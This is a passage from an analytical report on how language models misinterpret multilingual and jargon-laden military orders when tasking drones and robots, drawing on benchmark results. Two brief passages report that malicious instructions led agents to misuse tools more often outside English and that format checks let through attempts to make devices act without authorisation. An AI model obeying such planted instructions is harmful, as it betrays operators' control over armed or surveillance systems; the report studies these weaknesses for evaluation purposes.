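Coalition English can go wrong in several ways that need different remedies. The examples below are invented.

| Source of trouble | Example | Possible misreading | Tested in these three studies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | "Robots moves to GRANIT" | Software can't match the code word, or matches the wrong one | Yes, on civilian tasks |
| Word carried over from the first language | "Control the bridge" | The robots hold the bridge when the sender wanted it inspected | Not separately |
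| Mixed languages | "Secure the PC at GRANITE" | The robots guard a computer, not a command post | No |
| National military usage | "Send one squadron" | The force is several times too large or too small | No |

In French, "contrôler" often means to check or inspect, and related words in German and Polish can have the same meaning. A French speaker who writes "control the bridge" may want someone to look at it. A model that applies the US doctrinal meaning would more likely have the robots stay there and keep the enemy from using it. Similarly, the German "eventuell" means "possibly", so a German speaker who writes "eventually withdraw to GRANITE" may mean that withdrawal is an option, while a model could treat it as the plan.

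These orders are correct English, so a spelling or grammar checker would pass them. FABLE's vocabulary scale includes wrong word choices but combines them with limited range and awkward phrasing, so the results don't show how models handle this kind of mistake. Knowing the sender's first language would make the right reading more likely if a model could use that information without giving worse answers, but in the 2024 study the models' answers did get worse.

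In the mixed-language example, "PC" is the usual French abbreviation for a command post, "poste de commandement". A model would probably recognise it in a French sentence, but is more likely to read it as a computer when the surrounding words are English. Similarly, "CP" can mean command post in an English order, but in the French version of NATO's language standard it is the code for listening skill. Zhou and colleagues kept only requests in which every sentence appeared to be in the same language, so FABLE contains no deliberate test of switching between languages. The next section covers orders given wholly in another language.

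Differences in national usage may be the hardest of these problems to catch, because both sides can follow their manuals exactly. Using the wrong country's glossary would make the model more likely to misread an order, because an entry that is correct for that country would support the wrong meaning.

All three studies also used typed text, but the Pentagon's drone contest calls for voice control. Speech-recognition software could transcribe an accented word wrongly, and the language model might then receive a correctly spelled word that the officer never said.

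### Could a model do better than a human listener?

A model may understand second-language speakers more easily in some respects. On the NATO scale, a level 2 speaker usually controls simple sentences and often avoids complex ones, which leaves less room for idiom and understatement. The food reviews in the 2024 study fit this idea, as does the translation experiment, where simplified phrasing seemed to improve the results for one of the four instructions.

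In bad conditions, human listeners set a fairly low standard for models to meet. NATO describes a level 2 listener as someone who "only occasionally understands" words and phrases over an outdoor loudspeaker or in a highly emotional situation. Even a level 3 listener may not follow native speakers who talk very fast or use slang. Crossey reported that many non-native speakers on peace-support operations found native speakers harder to understand than each other, partly because of strong regional accents. They complained that nobody trained native speakers to adjust the way they talked. A model doesn't get tired, and its training data includes far more regional slang than most officers have encountered.

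A model could therefore plausibly do better sometimes than an exhausted soldier with level 2 English, but the evidence is indirect. The three studies compare models' results across different kinds of English, and none tests people on the same messages. Radio noise would also affect the software that transcribes speech.

Simple wording can also lose a distinction the order depends on. An officer with a limited vocabulary might write "take care of the bridge" and mean that the robots should guard, repair or destroy it. A human who was unsure could ask, or repeat the order back in other words, but a model with no way to ask will choose one of the three.

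## How much accuracy is lost when instructions come in lower-resource languages?

Language models usually get fewer tasks right when the instructions aren't in English. In tests from 2025 and 2026, accuracy mostly fell by between 2 and 17 percentage points for closed commercial models, and by up to 35 for open models small enough to run without a network. All of these tests used civilian tasks, such as shopping or booking a train. No one seems to have published a test of military orders in Ukrainian, Korean, Lithuanian or Pashto.

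A lower-resource language has little training text compared with English. Amharic, the working language of Ethiopia's federal government, is a clear example. Researchers often also test languages with plenty of text, such as Chinese, Spanish or German, which helps separate the effect of scarce text from other causes of lost accuracy.

### Why accuracy falls

Lower-resource languages have less training text, so a model gets fewer examples of each word and each sense. Military text is even scarcer. Training data probably includes many US field manuals but far fewer manuals in Lithuanian. A model may also fail to apply what it learned in English to other languages. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on a "cross-lingual knowledge barrier" that affects even large models. A model could therefore interpret "weapons tight" correctly in English and still misinterpret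 the equivalent phrase in Ukrainian.

Tokenization is another cause, because developers usually build a model's token vocabulary mostly from English text. "Bridge" is very likely a single token. The Ukrainian word for bridge, "міст", has four letters, and computers store each Cyrillic letter as two bytes, so software whose vocabulary contained no Ukrainian might split the word into eight pieces. Amharic characters take three bytes each, so software with no Amharic in its vocabulary might split each character into three. Modern vocabularies split words into fewer pieces than this, but they still tend to use more tokens for Ukrainian than for English.

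A model has to piece together a word's meaning from such fragments, and grammar makes this harder. Ukrainian nouns change their endings, so the code word ГРАНІТ (GRANITE) becomes ГРАНІТУ after the word for "to", and that form may not match the entry in the mission's list. An order with twice as many tokens also takes the model about twice as long to read, which matters most on a laptop or in a vehicle.

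Tools add another problem because developers usually write function names and permitted values in English, so an order in Ukrainian has to be turned into English before a tool can carry it out. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, tested all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instruction, the source text and the required answer. The language of the answer mattered most, and a mismatch in that language alone accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Their tasks were text exercises, but a model that answers a Ukrainian order with English values has to make the same kind of switch.

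### An argument in the wrong language

Suppose a Ukrainian officer wants two robots to guard the command post in sector В:

> Охороняйте командний пункт у секторі В.

The model produces this call:

```
assign_task(
  vehicles = ["robot_1", "robot_2"],
  task = "protect_site",
  site_type = "командний пункт",
  location = "sector_B"
)
```

The function is right, and "командний пункт" does mean command post. But the control program accepts only English values for the type of site, so it rejects the call and the robots don't move. The officer can at least see that something went wrong. A program with looser checks might replace the unknown value with a default, such as "checkpoint", and the robots would guard the wrong place.

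If someone corrected the site type and sent the call again, the location would cause a silent error. The Ukrainian letter В looks like a Latin B, but it is the third letter of its alphabet and usually sounds like a V or a W. If the officer's map labels its sectors А, Б and В, and the program calls the same sectors A, B and C, the officer's В is the program's sector C. The program would accept "sector_B" because that sector exists.

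Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, tested tool calls with requests in several languages, including Igbo, a Nigerian language with far less text online than English or Chinese. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, give the error rates for five models, as percentages:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
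| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

The models often understood the request and chose the right function, but copied values in the user's language where the software expected English. Every rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 requests per language. If so, GPT-5 made 27 errors in English and 57 in Chinese, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The three-point gap between its Chinese and Hindi results could easily be due to chance.

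Scarce training text can't explain these results on its own, because every model made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese. Models may write Chinese fluently enough to leave values in Chinese, but fall back on English, which the software required, when they are less sure of the language. Igbo requests may also contain more English words. Either way, a language's small share of the training text is a poor guide to how often this particular error will occur.

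Models also make the opposite error, writing a value in English when the tool expects the user's own language. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*. When a customer asked in Spanish for "pan sin gluten", a model added "gluten-free bread" to the order, which a Spanish-language shop's software might not find. On one set of Spanish requests, the open model Qwen2.5-14B chose the right tool 91% of the time, but wrote the arguments in the right language only 52% of the time and got the whole call right 32% of the time. These rates are much worse than a typical user would see, because the researchers kept only the 16% of conversation turns that were relevant to the problem, including some on which a model had already made this mistake.

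A military developer therefore can't rely on a rule such as "always write English". If the program lists types of site in English, the model has to give the type in English, but the name of a village, or the text of a message to its residents, should probably stay as the officer wrote it. Someone has to specify the expected language for each argument, and the model has to follow that specification even when the order mixes languages.

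### Longer tasks

The next three tests include multi-step tasks, in which the model may look something up, use the result and choose what to do next. Developers call a model that works this way an agent. A drone controller would have to work similarly to follow an order to search a village, report what is there and return.

Hofman and colleagues translated four existing sets of tasks into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On GAIA, a set of 165 everyday research tasks, an agent that used OpenAI's o1 model completed 47.4% of the tasks in English and 35.8% on average in the other languages. The web pages and tools mostly stayed in English, so only the request changed. Language made almost no difference on the mathematics problems, which the same agent attempted, or on the programming problems. Both sets consist largely of formulas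 and code.

Military orders mix details that look the same in most languages, such as grid references and vehicle numbers, with instructions that depend on ordinary grammar, such as "hold until the relief force has crossed". An order built from fixed fields should therefore lose less accuracy when the language changes than one written in free sentences.

The GAIA failures often began with the agent's first plan. Among tasks that the agent solved in English but in no other language, the first English plan was closer to the instruction's meaning in about 86% of cases. In another set of tasks, malicious instructions made an agent misuse its tools 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% of the time on average in other languages, so an agent that is less accurate in a language may also be easier to manipulate in it.

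Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues (2026) translated a widely used tool-calling benchmark into Arabic for *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* and ran it on five open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 5% to 10% on average when the request was in Arabic. English requests scored higher in 350 of 392 paired comparisons, and Arabic ones in 10. Some losses were much larger than the average, with scores of 80% or 90% in English often dropping to between 40% and 60% in Arabic. Accuracy fell more on tasks that needed several function calls than on simple ones. In conversations with several turns, the models often scored below 40% in English and below 20% in Arabic.

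Results were worse when the tool descriptions were in Arabic as well as the requests. These models had probably seen most of their examples of tool use in English. Translation mistakes may also account for part of the loss, since the translation was largely automatic, with little human review.

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company, switching one part of the system at a time from English into Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Filipino or Mandarin Chinese. Mean success was 0.62 with everything in English and 0.61 when only the conversation was in the local language. It fell to 0.55 when only the tool descriptions were translated, and to 0.51 when the company's rules and records were translated too.

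The figure for tool descriptions needs correcting because it covers only two of the three models. Judging by the detailed results, it leaves out Kimi-K2.5, the strongest, which averaged 0.78 with translated tools and about 0.75 with English ones. The other two, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, averaged 0.58 in English, so their loss was about 0.03. The fall to 0.51 is more reliable because it includes all three models. Scores ranged from 0.45 in Thai to 0.58 in Chinese.

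A coalition's system might also mix languages, if each country described its own drones in its own language. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B tools with descriptions in up to five languages. Mean success fell from 0.68 with English alone to 0.55 with all five. It dropped when Thai was added to English, and adding more languages lowered it comparatively little. The researchers call the effect modest. Its exact size is doubtful, because 0.68 is well above the 0.58 that the same two models averaged in the main English test.

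When everything was in the local language, the agents' most common mistakes were leaving out a required action and breaking one of the company's rules, each about six times per 100 turns. They passed wrong arguments less than once per 100 turns. *SEATauBench* includes software that converts local-language values into English before each call, which may explain why this rate is lower than the high error rates in Luo and colleagues' study. That software would have translated "командний пункт" in the example above, but it couldn't have restored an action that the agent left out.

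English results predicted a model's average success in the other languages well, but were less reliable for predicting whether it would succeed three times in a row. On that measure, the correlation with English ranged from 0.88 for Chinese to 0.49 for Thai. An army that tested models only in English could choose the one with the best average success and still not know how consistently it would follow a Thai ally's orders.

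### How far has the gap narrowed?

In the most recent comparison, *LOWAGENT* (October 2026), Monjur, Nisar and colleagues built six websites, including a railway ticket office and a government portal, each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. Agents had to find information or make changes, such as placing an order. The table gives the percentage of text-based tasks completed by each of six of the eight models.

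| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (closed) | 86.4 | 84.9 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 85.3 | 78.7 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | 83.6 | 74.7 | 72.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open) | 64.2 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 52.9 | 40.7 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 40.9 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 28.2 | 6.4 |

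Gemini loses only 1.5 points in Hindi and 7.3 in Amharic. But newer models don't always have smaller gaps. GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna in English and in three of the other four languages, and lost 15.6 points in Urdu. These models all ran at their lowest reasoning setting, which may have widened the gaps. In the Arabic study, a reasoning version of a small Qwen model beat the ordinary version in 96 of 112 comparisons and outperformed models many times its size. The tests in this section don't include the strongest closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, whose gaps may be smaller.

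The open models scored lower than the closed ones in English and usually lost more in other languages. GPT-OSS-20B completed nearly two-thirds of the English tasks but less than a third of the Amharic ones. This matters for military use because EdgeRunner 20B, the military model described earlier, is a fine-tuned version of GPT-OSS-20B. EdgeRunner's training on military documents may have changed its performance in other languages, but the company tested it in English. Kubrak and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B and the small Qwen models on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which could fit in a vehicle or a command post. Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.3 70B needed four of those cards. The open models in the table are older than the closed ones, and Gemma 4 would probably do better than Gemma 3.

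In one task from the study, an agent had to buy a product within a price limit. When instructed in English, it set the price filter and chose a valid item. When instructed in Bengali, it found the right kind of product but skipped the filter and picked an item that broke the limit. A drone controller that dropped a restriction in the same way might search the right village but cross a boundary that the commander had told it to respect.

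The websites were entirely in the local language, apart from items such as booking references and usernames, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the instruction's language. Adding cookie notices and pop-up advertisements cut Gemini's success rate from around 80% to below 20% in every language, a far larger drop than any change of language caused. A small gap between languages on websites without these interruptions therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will work in the field.

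### What training in the language adds

A small model can improve a great deal with suitable training. In *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools*, Emanuilov (2025) created TUCAN by training BgGPT, a family of open models that already handled Bulgarian well but used tools unreliably, on 10,035 conversations. The conversations were in Bulgarian, but most function descriptions stayed in English. His test had 120 cases, some of which required the model to decline to use a tool or to ask for missing information.

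| Size of model | Before training, % correct | After training, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion parameters | 50.00 | 78.75 |
| 9 billion | 78.33 | 86.67 |
| 27 billion | 86.67 | 87.50 |

Before training, the smallest model never called a function in the cases that needed one. It scored 50% because it got nearly all the other cases right. The largest model gained only one case, which may be due to chance. For a force that can run only a small model, though, 10,000 conversations is a manageable amount of training data. Emanuilov had commercial models write most of them from examples he made by hand.

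When a request lacked necessary information, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model responded correctly only 30% of the time, while the trained version did so every time. This matters for tasking because a drone controller needs to respond correctly when an officer forgets to name the vehicle.

TUCAN doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost in Bulgarian, because Emanuilov didn't run the same cases in English. Its scoring was also lenient about the kind of error in the Ukrainian example, because it ignored differences between Cyrillic and Latin spellings of the same word. A control program would have to convert between the spellings itself. Even with those differences ignored, wrong arguments were the most common error that remained after training.

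Chauhan and colleagues' results suggest that training can also teach a model which language an argument should be in. After training on Spanish examples, their model got the whole call right 67% of the time, up from 32%. In a separate test on unfamiliar tools, the training raised the share of calls with arguments in the right language by about 20 points for French and Italian, but lowered it slightly for Dutch. The model's score on English mathematics problems also dropped, from 70.8% to 62.2%. An army that trained a model on one ally's language would need to test it again in all the others, including English.

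Other studies found that training helped most outside English. When Monjur and colleagues trained two open models on 450 of their website tasks, success rose by about five points overall and by more in the four lower-resource languages. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar pattern with tasks in 29 languages, although more than two-thirds of the tasks were in English. Military developers would have trouble repeating this training because they would need realistic orders in each language, which armed forces rarely publish.

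### Translating orders into English first

A developer can avoid some of these problems by translating every order into English before it reaches the tasking model. The model then works in its strongest language, its English glossary matches the wording, and it has no foreign words to copy into the call. The developer also only has to test one tasking model, plus a translator for each language.

Hofman and colleagues tested translation into English on the GAIA tasks. Translating every request first raised average success in the eleven languages from 35.8% to 42%, which closed just over half of the gap with English. Letting the agent decide whether to translate gave 40.9%. The success rate of attacks fell from 47.3% to 40.4%, still well above the English rate.

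Translating an officer's order into English might help less than it did in this test. The researchers created the foreign-language requests by translating English ones, and translating those back was probably easier than translating something a Korean speaker had composed in Korean. But some of the requests were faulty to begin with. Native speakers who checked a quarter of the whole benchmark could confidently answer only 94.2% of the translated tasks, so part of the remaining gap may come from errors in the first translation that a second could not fix.

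Translation also adds a step that can fail. If translation preserved the meaning of 94% of orders, and the tasking model then interpreted 95% of those correctly, about 89% of orders would produce the right task. Translating first would help only if the model got fewer than 89% right in the original language. It could therefore start to reduce accuracy as models improve in that language.

In one example from *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026), a model answered a Bengali question correctly in Bengali but gave no valid answer in English. In another, it failed on a Yoruba question in either language alone but succeeded when the prompt contained both. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often each outcome occurs. They do suggest that developers should try including both the original military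 order and its translation in the prompt.

Military wording gives a translator more opportunities to go wrong. These examples are invented, but the terms are real:

| Original | What the sender means | Plausible translation | Possible wrong task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Зайняти висоту 215" (Ukrainian) | Occupy Hill 215 | "Take altitude 215" | A drone climbs to 215 metres |
| "Два трьохсотих" (Ukrainian) | Two wounded | "Two three-hundredths" | The system records a number and sends no medical help |
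| "До БЕРЕЗИ" (Ukrainian) | Go to the place code-named BEREZA | "To the birch" | The system can't find the place, or looks for a tree |

"Висота" means height, and Ukrainian soldiers use it for both a hill and a flying altitude. An infantry officer and a drone pilot could write almost the same sentence and mean different things. A translator that sees only the sentence has to choose one meaning, and its fluent English gives the tasking model no sign that the original order was ambiguous.

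Developers can protect some terms by hiding them from the translator. Hofman and colleagues masked code, equations and web addresses. Nguyen and colleagues masked identifiers and tool names, and translated the tools' permitted values first so the rest of the text would use the same terms. A military system could do the same with the mission's code words and a bilingual glossary. But the software would have to recognise БЕРЕЗИ as a form of БЕРЕЗА, and it could still miss slang like "трьохсотий", which may not be in any official glossary.

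No one appears to have published a test that translates military orders and checks the resulting task. An ordinary translation score wouldn't be a substitute, because it measures overall similarity. The mistranslation "Take altitude 215" differs from "Take Hill 215" by one word, so an automatic measure could score it quite highly.

### Languages missing from the tests

Coverage is poor for the languages that Western forces have most needed in recent conflicts or would need on NATO's eastern border. Hofman and colleagues include Korean and Russian, but not Ukrainian or any Baltic language. Kubrak and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark of tool use in Korean conversations. This makes Korean the best covered of these languages, but nobody seems to have tested it with military vocabulary.

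*MASSIVE-Agents* covers the most languages, with 47,020 function-calling examples in 52 languages and results for 21 models. Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues built the benchmark from an older collection of voice-assistant requests, which includes Latvian and Persian but not Ukrainian, Lithuanian, Estonian or Pashto. Dari, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, is a variety of Persian, but its vocabulary differs enough from that of Iranian Persian that a result for one is only a rough guide to the other.

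Estimating a model's accuracy in an untested language from its results in a related one can be misleading. Russian results might give some idea of how a model handles Ukrainian grammar and the Cyrillic alphabet, but they would be a risky guide to vocabulary, because a model that learned from much more Russian than Ukrainian might substitute Russian meanings. In Chauhan and colleagues' tests, training that helped with French and Italian didn't help with Dutch, which is less closely related to Spanish. For Pashto, even a rough estimate from these tests would be hard to justify.

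Most of the tests also use standard written language. Afghan and Arab soldiers often speak regional dialects, and many Ukrainians mix Ukrainian and Russian in the same sentence. Speech-recognition software has to transcribe this speech before a language model receives the order.

### Can software replace military linguists?

In 2026 the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, published an argument against relying on AI for wartime language needs. The tests support that argument. Accuracy tends to be lowest in the languages with the least text, and an army is also likely to have the fewest people who can notice mistakes in those languages. If the enemy jams the network, a unit may have to switch from a large commercial model to a small offline one, and small models have usually lost the most accuracy outside English. A linguist can also ask an officer which "висота" he meant,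 and may know from his accent or his unit what he is likely to mean.

The best argument for using translation software despite its errors is that often no linguist is available. The US military's basic course in Korean takes 64 weeks, so an army can't start training linguists after a crisis begins and have them ready in time. No army could put one in every vehicle either. For a platoon with no Ukrainian speaker, a translation that is right nine times out of ten could be much better than gestures and guesswork, at least for questions about roads or water. The same error rate would be unacceptable for an order to open fire. None of these tests compares software with an inexperienced interpreter on the same messages, so they can't show how often the software would do better.

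The reply is also a stronger argument for software that helps linguists than for software that replaces them. Native speakers who reviewed about 1,000 of the translations in *SEATauBench* found only four with errors serious enough to change the correct action or result. Linguists could check a mission's glossary, code words and standard orders in the same way before an operation, and every vehicle that used them would benefit. But they couldn't check in advance an order improvised during the operation, so a force that cut its linguists because the software did well on prepared text would need them most when plans changed.

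## How does a misread word become a wrong task?

A misread word becomes a wrong task when the misreading produces a value that the control program accepts. Otherwise, the program rejects the call and someone finds out. Nobody seems to have published how often either happens with realistic military orders, so the evidence here comes from an invented example with assumed inputs, a few simulations and civilian work.

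### An order with six specialised terms

Suppose a multinational brigade has an unarmed surveillance drone, call sign Raven, that is due to start a flight at 0600. An allied officer sends this invented order:

> Raven, rolex 20. Anchor at GRANITE, angels 3. Watch the CP until bingo.

"Rolex 20" moves the timetable twenty minutes later. To "anchor" is to circle over a point, and GRANITE is the brigade's code word for a bridge. "Angels 3" is a height of 3,000 feet above sea level. The CP is a checkpoint beside the bridge, although the mission file also lists a command post several miles away. "Bingo" is the fuel level at which an aircraft has to head home. A correct reading produces this call:

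```
watch(
  vehicle = "raven",
  start = "0620",
  position = "bridge_2",
  pattern = "circle",
  altitude_m = 914,
  target = "checkpoint",
  until = "fuel_for_return"
)
```

*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a civilian system in which a language model performs only the first step, and conventional software then plans a route and flies it. The model's output includes a type for each place, which later software uses to decide what the aircraft does there. For example, it lands at an airport but may drop cargo at a supermarket. A wrong type could therefore produce the wrong manoeuvre even if every later step worked perfectly. Pilots can correct the output after each step if they notice the mistake.

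The next table changes one reading at a time and leaves the other five correct.

| Term | Misreading | Change to the call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| angels 3 | 3,000 metres | altitude_m = 3000 | The program rejects it, because Raven's limit is 2,000 metres |
| rolex 20 | Twenty minutes, but earlier or later? | No call yet | The model asks the officer |
| anchor | Stay in one place | pattern = "hold" | Harmless, because a winged drone holds its place by circling |
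| GRANITE | Another nation's GRANITE, a different bridge | position = "bridge_5" | Silent error: Raven circles the wrong bridge |
| CP | Command post | target = "command_post" | Silent error: nobody watches the checkpoint |
| bingo | "Found it!" | until = "target_seen" | Silent error: Raven may leave as soon as it sees the checkpoint |

The outcome depends on the program's limits as much as on the misread word. If the model had taken "angels 3" to mean 300 feet, the altitude in the call would have been 91 metres, which is within Raven's limit. On low ground, the drone would have flown close enough for people at the checkpoint to hear it. Even a rejected call leaves the checkpoint unwatched until someone corrects the order.

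Few tests reward a model for asking a question, but *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) describes one that rewards something similar. Six models had to translate goals from ordinary English into PDDL, a formal language for planning software. When the software had no way to represent a goal, the correct answer was a short explanation of the problem instead of a translation.

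Many drone tests count valid commands, which are easier to measure than correct ones. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) paired a small DeepSeek model, which gave valid flight commands 38% of the time, with vision models that gave valid answers at least 98% of the time. A vision model's answer counted as valid if it was a yes or no about whether an object was in view, even if it was wrong. The DeepSeek pairings completed 0% to 5% of their missions, while the best pairing in the study completed 40%. These were small models from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

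### From single terms to whole orders

If a model reads each of n terms correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it reads the whole order correctly with probability pⁿ. Suppose that p is 0.95 and that checks stop a share c, here 70%, of the misread orders. Both numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. For Raven's six terms:

- whole order read correctly: 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74
- order misread: 1 − 0.74 ≈ 0.26
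- order misread and sent anyway: (1 − pⁿ)(1 − c) ≈ 0.08

About 8% of all orders would go out wrong. If the program held back the ones it caught, nearly one in ten of the orders sent would be wrong.

| Terms in the order | Each term read correctly | Whole order read correctly | Misread and sent, as a share of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 53% | 14% |
| 6 | 95% | 74% | 8% |
| 6 | 99% | 94% | 2% |
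| 12 | 95% | 54% | 14% |

With the same checks, the model would have to read each term in a six-term order correctly about 99.4% of the time to get the last figure below 1%.

The formula also counts every misreading as a wrong task, although the "anchor" example did no harm. A single catch rate does not show the large differences between kinds of check. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) cites a test in which models tried to make devices take unauthorized actions. A standard check of each call's format refused none of 138 such attempts, while a stricter check of permissions and ranges refused all of them. Raven's command-post error could pass both kinds of check, because the drone is allowed to watch a command post.

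Researchers can avoid the formula by scoring whole commands. *OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 computer-generated spacecraft commands full of spaceflight jargon. One example tells a craft to approach "slowly from the -V-bar", which means from behind along the target's direction of travel, then circle for two orbits and move off to 50 metres. The model had to fill in a mission form with everything the command specified and leave the rest blank for other software. Leading models got the entire form right 98% of the time. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters did so 75% of the time, or 88% when a checking program sent its mistakes back for revision.

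If every command had contained six terms with independent errors, 75% would correspond to about 95% per term, which happens to match the assumption above. But the commands varied, and the prompt and the form were written for this one job. The result is also only an analogy for military language, since it comes from a field with a fixed vocabulary and no unit code words.

### Why errors aren't independent

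In Raven's case, a model that reads GRANITE correctly has a good clue to "CP". The checkpoint is beside that bridge and the command post is out of sight, so an order to circle the bridge and watch the command post would make little sense. Such context helps the model avoid some errors, so it gets more whole orders right than a test of isolated terms would predict.

The same reasoning can spread a mistake. Suppose the software assumes that the officer belongs to a different brigade and loads that brigade's code words, so GRANITE becomes bridge 5. If the command post is beside bridge 5, the context now supports choosing "command post" as well. If the bridge were the only error, a program could notice that Raven wouldn't be able to see its target, but the second error is consistent with the first and makes the call look more sensible. A test that always supplies the right glossary would miss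 this problem.

The share of orders containing a mistake depends heavily on how the model's errors are distributed. If the model reads 95% of terms correctly and no six-term order contains more than one error, 30% of orders contain a mistake. If the errors all fall in the same orders, only 5% of orders are affected, but every term in them is wrong. If errors are independent, 26% of orders contain a mistake, which is close to the 30% maximum, but those orders have far fewer wrong terms on average than when errors cluster.

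*DrafterBench* (2025), which tests models on revising engineering drawings, offers some evidence that errors cluster in the same plans. With instructions in a structured style, OpenAI's o1 scored 60% on defining arguments, 71% on passing values between steps and 73% on calling functions. If each plan needed all three skills and the errors were independent, about 31% of plans would work, but o1 scored 50% on carrying out whole plans. The three skills may not combine that neatly, and o1 is an old model. Still, 50% is well below each of the separate scores, so a good result on single steps is a poor guide to the complete task.

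### Why a test score isn't an error rate

In the test of military rules by Johns and colleagues, the strongest models scored above 93% in most categories and did well on the one that covers terms such as "weapons tight". The share of tasks they would get wrong could still be much higher or lower than 7%.

Multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random among m options for the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/m. With four options, a score of 93% would mean the model could answer about 91% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 69%, the bottom of the range for the weaker models, would mean about 59%. The correction is therefore largest for the small models most likely to run on a vehicle. Question writers can make guessing harder, as in an example from Park and colleagues where the wrong answers use the same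 GPS and artillery surveying vocabulary as the right one.

Tests also weight rare and common terms equally, though an order may depend completely on a rare one. A model that could interpret every published term in Raven's order but didn't have the brigade's list of code words would get five of the six terms right (83%) and still have no way to find the bridge.

A plain percentage does not measure the consequences of a mistake. For *MA-Bench*, the test of staff work described earlier, planners gave each item a weight. A brief gains 9 points for a finding without which the analysis breaks down and 2 for a useful nuance, and it loses 9 for the worst kind of mistake. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of the mistakes on the planners' list, 3.1 per brief, but came fifth for covering what a brief should contain. Which model is better depends on whether an omission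 or a mistake would do more damage. A missed detail may lose a surveillance drone an hour of useful video, but the same misreading could kill someone if the drone is armed.

A single correct answer is also weak evidence, because the same instruction can produce different outputs on different runs, as *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) notes in discussing drone control. Even ten successes in ten independent trials are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 26%. Testers would need about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%.

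A test of the model alone doesn't measure how people affect the final error rate. They can make it much lower than the test score suggests by catching mistakes. An operator might see Raven turn the wrong way, or the officer might ask why the video shows a command post. But people can also miss mistakes, or repeat them with more authority.

### The closest tests of military tasking

No published study appears to have given models realistic military orders, with acronyms, brevity words and unit shorthand, and scored the resulting tasks. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested four small open models, running on an ordinary desktop processor, at a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, drones, ground vehicles and robots. The software gave each model the command, the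 three most relevant rules and the current state of the vehicles. A second copy of the same model, with different instructions, then checked the decision. Gemma-2B, the smallest of the four, had a 100% success rate and took about four seconds per command.

The sample commands are in plain English, such as "Send a drone to monitor the north gate", so the test provides little evidence about shorthand. Success in the test can also differ from doing what the sender meant. If someone orders every vehicle to the east gate, but a rule requires one at each gate, the correct response is to disobey. After the vehicles move, the checking model compares their positions with the first model's decision, so if the first model chose the wrong gate, a drone that went there could still pass.

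Ramos Silva and Burke ran a much larger civilian test, with over 1,000 simulated flights. Eight of the eleven models completed at least 90% of the flying missions in the main set. The software kept the drone inside its permitted area in all 110 trials in which the task would have taken it outside. Models from five companies also flew real drones on a mission they had not seen before, and all ten flights succeeded. But when a model had to supervise a mission of nearly 38 minutes, six of nine trials failed.

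Some of the failures on longer missions came from the drone software's wording. The software had information about only one leg of the mission but used words that described the whole mission, and the models acted on those reports. Misleading words can therefore come from the software as well as the operator, and nobody has thought to supply a glossary for the software's terms.

Singapore's air force has built a system for training air traffic controllers that covers nearly the full chain from speech to task. In the system, described in *ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026), speech-recognition software transcribes the trainee's instruction, keyword rules narrow down the type of command, a language model fills in the details, and a simulated aircraft responds. For example, "eagle one climb flight level two eight zero" becomes a climb for EAGLE 1 to flight level 280.

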